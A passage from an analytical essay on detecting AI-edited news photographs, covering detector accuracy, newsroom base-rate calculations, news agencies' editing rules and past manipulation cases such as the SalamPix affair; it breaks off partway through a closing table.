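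The problem may come partly from the example explanations used in training, which other models had written. People who reviewed a sample rated 18% unacceptable, mainly because of overly specific claims about texture, light or perspective. Training the model to give its verdict first, with extra weight on getting it right, restored its AUC to 87%. But an explanation written after the verdict cannot have contributed to it. A newspaper should therefore treat such an explanation as a suggestion of where to look, and if it mentions a wrong shadow, have someone check the shadow.

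The researchers also hoped to predict the likely purpose of an edit, so that software could distinguish a removed warning sign from a swapped dessert. One version of the model matched the reference label for purpose on 64% of the edits it detected, compared with 59% for always answering "benign aesthetic". On kinds of edit that were new to it, the model matched 51%, while always answering "benign aesthetic" would have matched 79%.

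### Compression and resizing

Photographs that circulate online are often smaller and more compressed than the originals, and both changes can weaken hidden traces of editing. On Nano-Banana's edits, strong JPEG compression (quality 50) lowered the AUC of Nguyen and colleagues' multimodal model from 93% to 80%. Halving each picture's width and height lowered the AUC to 75.5% and the hit rate from 60% to 10%.

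The forensic detectors were more robust to compression, but not always to shrinking. TruFor's AUC was still 96% after strong compression but fell to 73% at half size. MVSS-Net's AUC stayed at 100% in both cases, but cropping pictures to a random half of their width and height lowered it to 74% in the test that compared edits with identically processed originals.

Some older detectors perform much worse on compressed files. Pandolfini and colleagues compiled results for pictures fully regenerated by Stable Diffusion 2, in which the detector PatchCraft had an AUC of 98% on uncompressed files and 60% after moderately strong compression. Their own best detector lost only about two points across all their pictures, because its training had included repeatedly compressed images. Hive was still right at least 88% of the time when Nebioglu and colleagues blurred or compressed ordinary inpainted pictures.

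Developers can prepare a detector for compression by including compressed pictures in its training. Shrinking is harder to prepare for because it discards more detail. Neither compression nor shrinking explains the large failures on unfamiliar AI editors, because the researchers processed the pictures the detectors missed in the same way as the ones they recognized.

### Ten thousand pictures in a newsroom

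On Nano-Banana edits, Nguyen and colleagues' multimodal model had a hit rate of 60.1% and a false positive rate of 3.9%. If a newsroom used it to check 10,000 pictures from the public, 1% of them edited, it would flag about 60 of the 100 edited pictures and about 386 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only about 13% of the 446 flagged pictures would be edited, and about 40 edited pictures would be missed.

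The table repeats this calculation for other detectors and pictures. The 1% is an assumption, and Hive's false positive rate is an estimate based on its published accuracy figures.

| Detector and type of edit | Hit rate | False positive rate | Edited pictures flagged | Genuine pictures flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal model, Nano-Banana | 60.1% | 3.9% | 60 | 386 | 13% |
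| Multimodal model, Qwen | 39.5% | 18.7% | 40 | 1,851 | 2% |
| Retrained TruFor, Nano-Banana | 93.8% | 3.6% | 94 | 356 | 21% |
| Retrained TruFor, Qwen | 7.9% | 7.2% | 8 | 713 | 1% |
| Hive, whole picture reproduced | 83.4% | 0.6% | 83 | 59 | 58% |
| Hive, original background kept | 10.2% | 0.6% | 10 | 59 | 15% |

When edited pictures are rare, the false positive rate matters more than the hit rate. TruFor catches many more Nano-Banana edits than Hive, which catches 83%, but it also flags six times as many genuine photographs, so most of its flags are wrong. Lowering the false positive rate usually means raising the threshold, which makes the detector miss more edits.

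A flag is still some evidence that a picture has been edited. The multimodal model flags 60.1% of Nano-Banana edits and 3.9% of genuine photographs, so it is about 15 times as likely to flag an edit. If a picture has a 1% chance of being edited, a flag raises that to 13%, which is enough to justify a phone call to the photographer but not a public accusation. If an editor already thought the chance was 30%, perhaps because the account that sent the picture was new, a flag would raise it to 87%. Detectors are therefore much more useful for checking suspicious pictures than for screening every picture.

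If two detectors made unrelated mistakes, flags from both would raise the chance from 1% to about 70%. But detectors trained on the same editor may respond to the same whole-image trace. Both could then flag the same harmlessly retouched picture, and the second flag would add little.

The calculation also assumes that the newsroom's pictures resemble the test pictures. The multimodal model flagged 3.9% of genuine photographs in the main test but 18.7% in the test with Qwen, where the researchers had prepared the photographs differently. A newsroom would need to measure how often the model flags its own genuine photographs before it knew how much to trust a flag.

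### How far retraining goes

The best objection to premise 3 is that these failures are temporary. Developers can collect pictures from a new editor and retrain their detectors on them, and the results for software included in the training are often excellent. Leng and colleagues retrained a detector on pictures from all seven of their generators, and it then correctly classified more than 90% of the pictures from each. MVSS-Net, retrained on Nano-Banana, detected all 1,950 edits in the main test and flagged no genuine photographs.

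Better training can also help with unfamiliar generators. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) tune an image generator to make pictures that an existing detector mistakes for real ones, then train the detector on those pictures. During tuning, a penalty keeps the pictures close to the generator's normal output so that they still look realistic. Using only Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the generator, they raised one detector's average accuracy across seven test collections from 87.4% to 93.9%. Its accuracy on one of the collections stayed above 90% after the images were blurred, compressed or resized.

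This is good evidence that a detector can work without being trained on images from every generator. However, the method was tested on wholly generated images, in which every part can carry a trace. The improved detector was also much less accurate on pictures from FLUX, where it was right only 66.8% of the time, up from 49.3%.

Improvements on edits have been much smaller. Nguyen and colleagues added 1,355 edits by seven other editors to the training data of one of their models. Its AUC on edits by five editors not used in its training was 62.7%, compared with 59.1% when they added the same number of Nano-Banana edits instead. At its standard threshold, the model trained with the seven editors' edits flagged 39% of the genuine photographs in that test, compared with 6% for the model without any additions.

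Training the multimodal model on five times as many edits from a single editor, Nano-Banana, raised its AUC on Qwen's edits from 67% to 72% but lowered it from 48% to 44% on older edits made with DALL-E 2. To stop the model from relying on Nano-Banana's trace, the researchers also included 3,000 training pictures with the edit undone and labeled them genuine, but the model still distinguished such pictures from real photographs almost as well as before.

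Retraining also has limited effect when the background is original. Nebioglu and colleagues trained four models on such pictures, and the best was right 75.3% of the time. Training on a mixture of these pictures and ordinary inpainting is more practical, since it preserves most of a detector's ability on ordinary inpainting. But the best mixture reached only 69.4% on pictures with original backgrounds, and 58.6% when they came from an inpainting model not used in training. Accuracy rose by about 7.5 points for every tenfold increase in training data, so collecting more pictures would close the gap slowly.

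Retraining therefore works best when developers know which editor a forger used and can get plenty of its output. Collecting output from a popular public editor takes only time and a modest amount of money, because anyone can submit photographs and save the results. But a forger can choose an editor released last week or an open model that someone has modified privately. A news photograph has most of its influence in the first hours, which may be before developers have retrained any detector to recognize that editor's work.

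Where fakes are easy to make, an observer who sees the photograph of the mayor taking an envelope is 53% confident that the handover happened. If the observer checks the picture with TruFor retrained on Nano-Banana and it raises no flag, the observer's new confidence depends on which editor a forger would have used. If any forger would have used Nano-Banana, confidence rises to about 95%, because the detector would probably have caught a fake. If a forger would have used Qwen's editor, confidence stays at 53%, because TruFor flags genuine photographs almost as often as it flags Qwen's edits. Premise 3 is therefore false for some known editors and largely true for unfamiliar ones, and an observer rarely knows which kind a forger would have used for an anonymous picture.

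## Which edits news agencies allow

Premise 4 is that newsroom rules do not make up for what viewers and forensic detectors miss. News agencies such as The Associated Press (AP), Reuters and Agence France-Presse (AFP) supply photographs to newspapers and broadcasters, which rely on the agencies to check them. The agencies' basic rule is much older than AI editing. In 1990, when AP was moving to digital processing, its executive photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, told staff in a memo reproduced by Nieman Reports that electronic imaging raised new questions but the answers came from old values, and that AP "does not alter photographs".

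*The Integrity of The Image*, a study of media organizations' rules, found broad agreement that nothing may be digitally added to or removed from a picture. The only retouching the organizations generally permit is removing sensor dust or scratches on a scan. Some also permit blurring a face or a license plate when the law requires it or they judge it necessary. Anyone who alters a picture for use as an illustration must label it as one.

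Photo agencies, including AFP and Getty Images, generally let photographers crop a picture if the crop keeps important context, and lighten or darken it subtly, but don't let them turn a gray sky blue. The University of South Wales' *How news organisations decide whether a photo is 'too edited'* explains that agencies such as Getty are strict because they could misinform the public and lose its trust by supplying an altered picture.

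### The rules and their dates

AP sets out its photo rules in *Telling the Story* (version online in December 2025). Its first guidance on generative AI, Amanda Barrett's *Standards around generative AI*, dates from August 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported on it. It does not allow staff to use generative AI to add or subtract any element of a photograph. AP has since updated its AI rules, so the 2023 wording on photographs may have changed. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) describes a July revision that covers research, translation and headlines, and White's *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026) lists a further announcement in October.

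Johnson's *Reuters on Photoshop Usage* recounts that Reuters posted its editing rules in 2007, the year after it distributed altered pictures. Its handbook still included a guide to photo standards and Photoshop in 2011, and *The use of Photoshop* (2015) reproduces the guidance.

World Press Photo, a foundation that runs an annual contest for news and documentary photography, has the most detailed rules on AI. They appear in its *2026 Contest Judging Procedures* and, with more examples, in its guide *What counts as manipulation*. In the table, "not named" means the rules do not mention the edit specifically, although a general ban may still cover it.

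| Edit | AP (December 2025; AI guidance from 2023) | Reuters (2007; guidance reproduced in 2015) | World Press Photo (2026 contest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if it removes extraneous details |
| Tone and color | Minimal changes that do not substantially alter the scene | Basic correction; no automatic levels | Allowed unless colors shift significantly or content disappears |
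| Dust removal | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Blurring | No blurred backgrounds; faces almost never obscured | No toning that disguises an element | No phone portrait mode; some children's identities must be hidden |
| Removing objects | Banned | Banned | Banned, including shadows and marks on the body |
| Generative fill | Banned for adding or removing elements | Not named, but additions and deletions banned | Automatic disqualification |
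| AI enlargement | Not named | Not named | Banned |
| Phone or in-camera processing | Not named | No in-camera sharpening or saturation | Standard mode only |

Two other organizations have much shorter rules. In its June 2026 rules, the German agency dpa (2026) forbids using AI to generate or manipulate photographs or videos that it distributes as news. Read literally, this bans AI enlargement as well as generative fill. The US National Press Photographers Association's code of ethics mentions no software. The undated version reproduced in CUNY's *Photo Ethics* requires editing to preserve a picture's content and context, and forbids manipulating images "in any way that can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects".

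The detailed rules protect what the camera recorded, even where an edit would bring the picture closer to what a witness saw. This fits the causal account of photographic evidence. Associated Press rules forbid removing "red-eye", the glow that a flash produces in a person's pupils, although nobody at the event would have seen it. World Press Photo similarly forbids removing reflected spots of light. The exceptions are small. For example, a photographer may remove a speck of dust because it was on the sensor and never part of the scene.

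Blurring is harder to set rules for because a newsroom may have a duty to hide someone's identity. For example, World Press Photo's code of ethics requires photographers to obscure the identity of children who are victims of sexual abuse. The Associated Press says it "almost never" obscures a face, but that a photographer can sometimes choose an angle from which nobody could identify the person, which protects them without altering the photo.

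### Tools, content and misleading the viewer

News agencies' rules restrict three things. A tool rule limits the software or camera settings a photographer may use, whatever the result. A content rule limits changes to what the picture shows, whatever software is used. A viewer rule forbids misleading the audience, even with an unedited photograph.

Most organizations combine these kinds of rules. One sentence of the Reuters code, quoted by Fotoferia, contains both a content rule and a viewer rule: "no additions or deletions, no misleading the viewer" by using tone and color to disguise part of an image. Reuters also has a separate list of banned tools. According to Reviewed's *Reuters Issues New Photoshop Rules for Photographers*, it includes the eraser, airbrush, brush and paint tools, and outside plug-ins for sharpening.

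The next table applies a simplified version of each rule to some invented cases.

| Case | Tool rule against generative AI | Content rule | Viewer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative fill removes a speck of sensor dust | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| An ordinary cloning tool removes a lamppost behind a speaker | Allowed | Banned | Probably allowed |
| A crop cuts out the police officers a protester is shouting at | Allowed | Usually allowed | Banned |
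| A photographer has a bystander repeat a gesture and does not disclose it | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| A newspaper prints a clearly labeled AI illustration | Banned | Banned if presented as a photograph | Allowed |

A rule against misleading viewers comes closest to what readers care about, but people can disagree over whether an edit misleads. Such rules also differ on whether intent matters. World Press Photo forbids staging events with the intention to mislead, so a photographer could plead good faith. The press photographers' code covers manipulation that "can" mislead, whatever the photographer intended.

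Rules based on tools leave less room for dispute, but they can allow misleading edits and flag harmless ones. CAPA's *AI Summary* (2026), a list from a Canadian photography association, sorts editing tools by whether they add synthetic pixels. It classes content-aware healing in the program Photopea as safe, although a photographer could use such a tool to erase a person, which would break every agency's content rule. For Photomator, it flags noise reduction, which is usually harmless.

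Rules that list tools are also difficult to write when AI is built into ordinary software. World Press Photo permits limited use of AI noise reduction and automatic adjustments if they make no significant change to the picture and neither add nor remove information. The organizers and the jury decide how much is acceptable. Its rule for phones excludes panoramas, portrait mode and HDR, which combines exposures to show detail in both bright and dark areas. But many recent phones also merge several exposures in their standard mode, so a photographer who follows the rule may still submit a picture that software assembled.

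Tool rules have a practical advantage over content rules because some detectors, like those that Nguyen and colleagues retrained, recognize the AI editor instead of the edit. These detectors are poor at enforcing a content rule but suit an agency that bans the editor altogether.

### Raw files at Reuters

In November 2015, Reuters told freelance photographers to stop sending pictures they had processed from raw files. A raw file holds the sensor's readings before most processing, and the photographer later turns it into a picture on a computer. Reuters wanted the finished JPEGs that the camera itself makes when it takes the shot.

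*Reuters raw photos ban worldwide* (2015) called the ban drastic, because photographers can often get a much better picture from a raw file without changing the essence of the scene. A photographer who carefully brightens a dark street from a raw file breaks no content rule and misleads nobody, but Reuters would refuse the photo under the 2015 policy. The policy also could not replace a content rule, since anyone can remove a person from a JPEG.

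The argument for the policy is that it left photographers less room for judgment. Heavy toning can remove objects from a picture. World Press Photo disqualified 20% of the entries in the next-to-last round of its 2015 contest after comparing them with the raw files, and its jury chair, Michele McNally, explained that some toning had turned areas so black that whole objects vanished. Cameras also process the JPEGs they produce, setting the contrast and sometimes sharpening the picture or strengthening its colors. Reuters had already banned in-camera sharpening and saturation, which left less processing in the JPEGs it now required.

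Reuters was worried about what photographers do with raw files, but World Press Photo uses the files as proof of what the camera recorded. For each entry still in the contest, a photographer can submit either one raw file or an original JPEG with at least three frames taken before it and three after. The extra frames are presumably required because an edited JPEG can look like an original, but a forger would have to make the same change consistently in seven pictures.

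### "Enhanced" pictures of real events

Enhancement is harder to judge than removing a person or adding an envelope, because the event is real and the user may want only a clearer view of it. AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (March 2026) describes a widely shared picture of a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from a jet. Some news outlets published the picture, although the pilot appeared to have only four fingers on each hand. AFP's fact-checkers found SynthID, Google's AI watermark, in the image.

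The scene seems to have been genuine. A video showed the same encounter, satellite imagery confirmed the location, and there were reports that day that Kuwait had mistakenly shot down three US warplanes. AFP also found an earlier copy on Telegram that matched the shared picture except that it was blurry and had none of the detail in the pilot's face. Someone had probably edited the blurry picture with a Google model.

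A viewer rule gives an uncertain result here, because people who believed the picture were right that a pilot had come down in Kuwait and met a local man, but wrong to think they could see the pilot's face. A content rule is much easier to apply, because the sharp version contains facial features that are missing from the blurry one, and a person or a program added them.

Other enhanced pictures changed what appeared to have happened, as well as the details. After Iranian strikes on Iraq on March 1, social media users shared an enhanced picture of a huge blaze near Erbil airport. AFP found that the original showed a much smaller fire and smoke column, with duller colors. Earlier, in January, an enhanced frame from a video of federal agents shooting Alex Pretti in Minneapolis spread online. Pretti was holding a phone, but some people who saw the enhanced frame mistook the phone for a weapon,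 which could affect whether they thought the shooting was justified.

The same problem arose on a smaller scale in November 2026, when Olivia Reingold, a reporter for The Free Press, attended an election-night event for Abdul El-Sayed, who won a US Senate seat in Michigan. She posted a picture of a woman with luxury accessories and listed the designer brands she had seen there. The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* reports that several outlets noticed oddities, including details on the bag and shoes that the real designs do not have. Reingold replied that she had used ChatGPT to brighten and sharpen the picture, that the woman was wearing those items, and that "the observation holds."

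Her defense judges the picture by what viewers concluded from it. If she identified the brands correctly, it misled nobody about them. But readers have to take her word for that, with the picture serving only as an illustration, because ChatGPT had altered the kind of small details that distinguish a Chanel bag from an imitation. AP's 2023 guidance and dpa's rules would both have prohibited the picture, but neither applies to a Free Press reporter's social media account.

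### Why invented detail is an addition

World Press Photo immediately excludes pictures enlarged with AI tools such as Adobe Super Resolution, on the grounds that these tools introduce new information. This reason follows from how the tools work and applies regardless of anyone's motives.

Suppose an agency photographer's picture of the mayor in the parking garage is blurred, with a pale shape in the mayor's hand that could be an envelope or a phone. The chance of getting such a blur is 0.6 if the object is an envelope and 0.3 if it is a phone, so the likelihood ratio in favor of an envelope is 2. The photographer then runs the picture through an enhancement tool. The tool turns shapes like this one into a crisp envelope 80% of the time, whatever the object was, because it has only the blur to work from. The chance of ending up with a crisp envelope is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 if the object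 was an envelope and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 if it was a phone, so the ratio is still 2.

An observer who at first thought an envelope was 10% likely should now think it about 18% likely. But an observer who takes the crisp envelope as something the camera recorded might consider that image 100 times more likely if an envelope was there than if it wasn't, and would then be 92% confident. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A tool that receives only a blurred picture cannot add information about the scene, and any extra detail comes from the pictures the model learned from. Software that combines several frames of a video can add real detail that one frame lacks if the other frames contain it.

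The photographer in this example meant no harm and may believe that the tool revealed the envelope. A viewer rule that depends on intent would excuse the picture. Under a content rule, the envelope is an addition, just as if the photographer had painted it in. World Press Photo made a similar distinction in an archived statement from 2023, where it held that generative AI tools cannot create photographs, however realistic their output looks, because a photograph captures light on a sensor or film.

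Preference training may make this kind of error more common. The score that decided which edits entered Apple's Pico-Banana-400K collection included sharpness, so an edit with a blurred but faithful hand could score lower than one with a sharp, invented hand. A judge who sees only the blurry original and the edit cannot check the new details against the scene. However, preference training did not clearly cause the errors in any of the cases above, because a model trained only to imitate sharp photographs would also invent detail.

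### Whom the rules bind

The rules matter to premise 4 because agencies can enforce them without having to spot anything wrong in the finished picture. World Press Photo's procedure is the clearest example. Photographers whose entries reach the late stages must hand over the files as the camera recorded them or be disqualified. Two independent analysts compare the files with the entries. The organizers exclude any picture with an added or removed object, while the jury decides about heavy toning. Outside researchers then check facts about the winning pictures, such as the place, the date and whether the event happened.

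An analyst can detect even a seamless edit by comparing the edited photograph with the original file. If a photographer has erased a security camera from a garage wall, the analyst will see it in the original but not in the edited version, however natural the bare wall looks. To avoid detection, the photographer would have to forge the original too, or photograph a staged scene. Some cameras now digitally sign their files, which makes forging an original harder.

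Agencies also have power over their photographers' careers. J-Source recounts that AP "severed ties" with a Pulitzer-winning freelancer who had altered a picture from Syria. Atencia-Linares and Artiga thought this kind of punishment could keep a signal honest, and it works best where an editor can ask for the original at any time.

*The use of Photoshop* instructs Reuters photographers to trust the pictures desks with basic preparation, and lets senior photographers decide how much editing each photographer may do. Since desk editors also work on pictures before customers receive them, they must follow the same rules as photographers. An editor who runs a dark picture through an AI enhancer can add details that the camera never recorded.

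An agency has less control over pictures that come from outside. dpa writes its AI ban into contracts with regular suppliers and reviews all their pictures. It chooses international partners, such as AP, that work to the same standards. It checks single purchases and pictures from some foreign photo agencies when it sees a reason to. It also shares a blacklist of suspicious sources with a group of other photo agencies, which helps against repeat offenders but not against first-time forgers.

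In its 2023 guidance, AP asks journalists to treat outside material with the usual skepticism, try to identify the original source, run a reverse image search and look for similar reports from trusted media. Barrett warned that altered content might show no signs of alteration, and told staff not to use anything if they had any doubt about its authenticity. These checks would help with the pilot picture because an earlier copy existed, but much less with a picture that a forger had edited before posting it anywhere.

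In the mayor's case, if an agency's rules and penalties keep the chance of a false picture from its own staff at 0.001, as it was when convincing fakes were rare, an observer can still be about 98% confident in a staff photograph, however good AI editors become. If the same picture comes from a stranger and passes no effective check, confidence stays at 53%. As far as the rules go, premise 4 is therefore false for staff photographers who expect their agency to enforce them. It is largely true for pictures from strangers, because a desk that refuses every picture it doubts can still accept a good forgery it has no reason to doubt.

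## How manipulated news photographs were found out

A ban on altered pictures protects readers only if somebody catches the people who break it. In the best-known cases since 2003, people first discovered the manipulation through a visible flaw, a comparison with another photograph, doubts about the supplier or a confession. Forensic tests sometimes followed. Better editing tools could undermine some of these ways of discovering manipulation much more than others.

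### Photographers who altered their own work

On March 31, 2003, the Los Angeles Times printed a front-page picture by Brian Walski, a staff photographer covering the invasion of Iraq. In it, a British soldier near Basra gestures at a crowd of civilians while a man carrying a child approaches. Walski had made the scene by merging two frames he took moments apart. An employee of the Hartford Courant, which had also used the picture, noticed that some people in the crowd appeared twice. Walski admitted the change by phone, and the newspaper fired him within a day, according to Kaptur, a website about the photography business. An editor's note told readers that the paper's policy forbade altering the content of news photographs.

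On August 5, 2006, Reuters distributed a picture of smoke over Beirut after an Israeli air strike, taken by Adnan Hajj, a freelancer in Lebanon. Hajj had copied parts of the smoke to make it look thicker. Bloggers noticed repeated curls in the smoke, and Reuters withdrew the picture the next day. Critics then found a second altered picture, in which an Israeli jet that had dropped one flare appeared to have dropped three. Hajj said he had only been trying to remove dust marks. Reuters stopped working with him and withdrew all 920 of his photographs, although only those two were found to be altered.

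Narciso Contreras, a freelancer for AP, photographed a Syrian rebel fighter taking cover in September 2013. A colleague's video camera lay in the corner of the frame, and Contreras covered it with a copied patch of ground. AP distributed the picture and learned of the change only in January 2014, when Contreras told its editors. The agency compared nearly 500 of his other pictures with the original files and found no other alterations. It still stopped working with him and removed all his work from its public archive.

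Walski and Hajj were caught because they copied pixels, which leaves repetitions that a patient viewer can find. A generative editor makes new smoke or bystanders, so a forger using one today would probably not leave that clue. Contreras also copied pixels, but in a small patch of bare ground, and his edit went undetected for almost four months. It might never have been discovered if he hadn't disclosed it. Removing the camera changed little about what the picture showed of the fighting, but he could have removed a weapon from the same spot the same way.

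### Pictures from official sources

News agencies also distribute handouts, which are pictures that governments, companies and royal households supply. The agency usually has no original file to check because its own photographer didn't take the picture. In 2008, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a picture of a missile test with a fourth missile added to hide a misfire. Kaptur recounts that the picture reached front pages worldwide through AFP before the New York Times exposed the manipulation within a day. AP had obtained a version of the same scene with only three missiles in the air.

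On March 10, 2024, Kensington Palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her three children, the first official picture of her since an operation in January. AP, Reuters, AFP and Getty Images distributed it, then withdrew it within hours. AP said that the source appeared to have manipulated the image, and pointed to a mismatch around Princess Charlotte's left hand. The next day the princess apologized and said that, like many amateur photographers, she sometimes experimented with editing. The mismatch showed that someone had edited the picture, but because the palace did not publish the original, outsiders could not establish everything that had been changed.

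The picture that US President Donald Trump posted in September 2026 is a clearer test of comparison, because many cameras recorded the same event. On September 23, Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. A B-1 bomber flew over them during the welcome, and Trump grimaced. The picture he posted on Truth Social the next morning shows him saluting with a composed face.

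Madsen's *Trump delte manipuleret billede* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., compared the post with a picture by the AFP photographer Brendan Smialowski. In the posted image, Trump's expression was different and one of his gloves was missing. The aircraft, parts of the background, Xi's appearance, and the face and clothes of a woman behind Trump also differed. The press had identified the woman as Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol. The Daily Beast's *Trump Makes Baffling Edit to His Big Moment*, published the same morning, used live footage to confirm that Trump had worn both gloves up to and during the salute.

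Social media users had already found many of these differences. Raw Story's *'Where's Melania?' Trump pic raises eyebrows* (2026) collected their comments by 10:15 that morning. Some compared the post with a press photograph credited to Reuters, and one zoomed in on oddly drawn service members. One user also counted three arms on Trump, but another replied that the extra arm belonged to Melania Trump, who was standing behind him and visible in other pictures.

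News outlets also disagreed about the first ladies. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* reports that someone had digitally erased several people, but adds that the two women may have been cropped out or hidden from view. The Daily Beast says that Trump chose one of the few pictures that showed neither woman. If that is right, they were not edited out.

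Comparison also did not reveal who edited the picture or how. RTL's *Fälschung?* (2026) reports that experts believed AI was involved. According to Madsen, nobody outside knew who had made the changes. The Jerusalem Post reported that neither Trump nor the White House had commented by September 25.

The oddly drawn service members would have raised suspicion even without another photograph for comparison. The president's new expression probably would not have, because viewers expect a president to look composed at a military ceremony. Comparison was therefore most necessary for the edit that mattered most to the record of the event. Comparison was even easier in January 2026, when the White House posted a picture of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong crying after her arrest. Fortune (2026) reports that the account of Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had already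 posted the original, in which Levy Armstrong was not crying.

Some official pictures cannot be compared with independent photographs. Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had not appeared in public since the attack that killed his father on February 28, 2026, so there were no recent press photographs to compare with his portraits. In July, CBC's *Fact check* (2026) concluded that someone had edited or generated the latest portrait with Google AI, but did not determine which. Fact-checkers may have identified the company from Google's SynthID watermark. In September, Díaz-Merry's *La nueva foto oficial del líder supremo de Irán* (2026) reported that the next official portrait was also made with AI.

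### The SalamPix affair

In early 2026, suspect pictures from SalamPix, an Iranian photo agency, reached newspapers and broadcasters through agencies they had good reason to trust. SalamPix supplied the pictures to Abaca Press, an established French agency, which passed them to the databases of other agencies, including dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago in Germany and ANP, the Dutch national news agency. The German news magazine Der Spiegel, the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws and many other outlets then published some of the pictures.

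One picture appeared to show an Iranian gunman firing at protesters on January 8. Others appeared to show Iran's war with the US and Israel, which began at the end of February. Few foreign photographers could work in Iran, so newsrooms badly needed pictures from there and had little to compare them with.

According to Kaptur, the discovery began when Belga, the Belgian news agency, told ANP that it had doubts about SalamPix's material. ANP checked the pictures' metadata, the information a file stores about how it was made, and ran forensic tests. It found several signs that pictures were not authentic. In early March, Dutch media reported that ANP had removed roughly 1,000 photographs from its database.

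According to *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026), RTL Nieuws announced two days after those reports that it had used three of the pictures on its website and in its app. It had removed them after ANP warned it, and it published an explanation of which pictures it had taken down and why. Der Spiegel then acknowledged that it had also used a manipulated picture. Many agencies blocked SalamPix or sent customers kill notices withdrawing its pictures.

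Baig and Kietzmann work for Deutsche Welle (DW), a German broadcaster that had also published SalamPix pictures. DW removed all of them and added a correction to each article. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI* lists Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Stern and several other German outlets as affected.

According to The Decoder's summary of an investigation by Der Spiegel, an Iranian photographer admitted obtaining pictures from a platform run by the Revolutionary Guards and adding them to the agency's system without labeling them. Abaca's chief executive, Jean-Michel Psaila, conceded that SalamPix had worked sloppily. The failure would have been serious even if every picture had been genuine, because customers thought they were buying an agency's photographs when they were getting a military organization's handouts.

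### What was generated, altered or only suspected

ANP removed the 1,000 pictures because it no longer trusted their supplier. Published accounts give a specific reason for doubting only a few of them, so the figure is not a count of fakes.

| Pictures | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An Iranian aircraft carrier from the air; Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba; an embassy building in Niger | Probably generated | Forensic analysis for Der Spiegel |
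| An explosion in Tehran | Traces of the AI tool FLUX.2 | Forensic analysis for Der Spiegel |
| A street in Tehran after a missile strike; the gunman of January 8 | Generated, according to DW | Visible flaws |
| Three pictures that RTL Nieuws published | Generated, according to ANP | ANP's warning to RTL Nieuws |
| A street protest in Mahabad, dated November 2022 | Generated, according to DW | Visible flaws |
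| Iranian schoolgirls | No sign of AI | Forensic analysis for Der Spiegel |
| The rest of the roughly 1,000 | Suspected only | ANP's distrust of the supplier |

Some rows may overlap. For example, the explosion that Der Spiegel had tested and the street scene that DW examined may be the same picture.

Neuramancer, a German forensics company, carried out the tests for Der Spiegel. The Decoder reports that Neuramancer examined five pictures that were already under suspicion, so the four positive results are little guide to how much of the rest of SalamPix's archive was manipulated. The prior suspicion does make each positive result more convincing, because a false alarm is less likely when a picture is already suspect. The negative result, for the picture of the schoolgirls, is weaker evidence because forensic detectors miss many pictures made with unfamiliar software.

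The FLUX.2 traces do not show whether the explosion happened. FLUX.2 can edit an existing photograph as well as generate a new one, and Nebioglu and colleagues found that a detector can flag a picture whose content nobody changed. Someone might have used FLUX.2 to generate the whole scene, to add the explosion to a photograph of a real street, or only to sharpen a blurry photograph of a real explosion.

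DW's evidence has a similar limit. Baig and Kietzmann zoomed in on the Tehran street and found writing in no real language on a wall and a car, bulging walls and windows, and vehicles that match no existing model. The gunman is wearing two different shoes, and his right hand is missing a piece and does not match its shadow. In the Mahabad picture, some of the fingers look as if they were made of wood. Flaws like these mean that AI software probably drew parts of a picture, but enhancing a photograph can also cause them. The "enhanced" picture of the US pilot in Kuwait gave him four fingers on each hand, although the encounter appears to have been real.

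Baig and Kietzmann also say people altered some of the pictures digitally, apparently without AI, though all the examples they analyze are AI images. The public record therefore clearly shows that the supplier passed on AI images as photographs, but it is less conclusive about most of the individual pictures.

### How the pictures got past so many checks

The SalamPix pictures were not especially seamless. Anyone who zoomed in on the picture of the Tehran street could have seen that the writing in it was nonsense. At least some of the pictures spread because nobody looked closely, and fooling people with them did not require an editor trained on human preferences.

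The reason is partly the volume of pictures. ANP receives about 60,000 a day from 129 partner agencies, according to Kaptur, and DW receives an average of 140,000. At one minute per picture, checking ANP's daily intake would take 1,000 hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts. Software could screen the pictures faster, but even a detector with Hive's estimated false positive rate of 0.6% would flag about 360 genuine pictures a day at ANP.

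Agencies check a supplier when they first accept it and afterward mostly trust what it sends. German law supports this arrangement through a doctrine called agency privilege, which courts developed over about fifty years. Under it, a publisher can generally rely on material from a recognized agency without verifying it. The protection ends when the publisher has a concrete reason for doubt, and a kill notice obliges the publisher to remove the picture quickly.

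A picture that passes through several organizations appears to get several checks. Suppose the photograph of the mayor taking an envelope reaches a magazine through a small local agency, a foreign distributor and a national picture database. Fakes are easy to make, so the chance of a false picture is 0.05 before any checks. If all four organizations checked it independently and each caught half of the fakes, only one fake in sixteen would get through. The likelihood ratio would rise from 10 to 160, and an observer who first thought the handover 10% likely would become about 95% confident. If only the local agency checked and the others relied on it, the picture would carry the same four names, but the ratio would be 20 and the observer's confidence 69%.

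If the local agency is dishonest, even that one check fails and confidence stays at 53%. Something similar happened with SalamPix, where someone inside the trusted network was adding the unlabeled pictures.

Some German magazines have reportedly responded by asking agencies to accept full liability for fakes. Kaptur argues that this is unfair, since publishers use far more AI imagery than agencies do, and that it would give publishers less reason to check images themselves. The magazines' request is also reasonable, because the agency closest to the photographer can ask for the original file much more easily than a magazine three steps away, and so should have the strongest incentive to ask. But making a large German database liable won't give that agency this incentive unless the database imposes the same terms on its foreign suppliers.

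### Which routes survive seamless edits

The table sorts the cases by what first led to the discovery. Later evidence often came from another route.

| Case | First route | Time from release to discovery | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walski, 2003 | Visible flaw | About a day | Dismissal |
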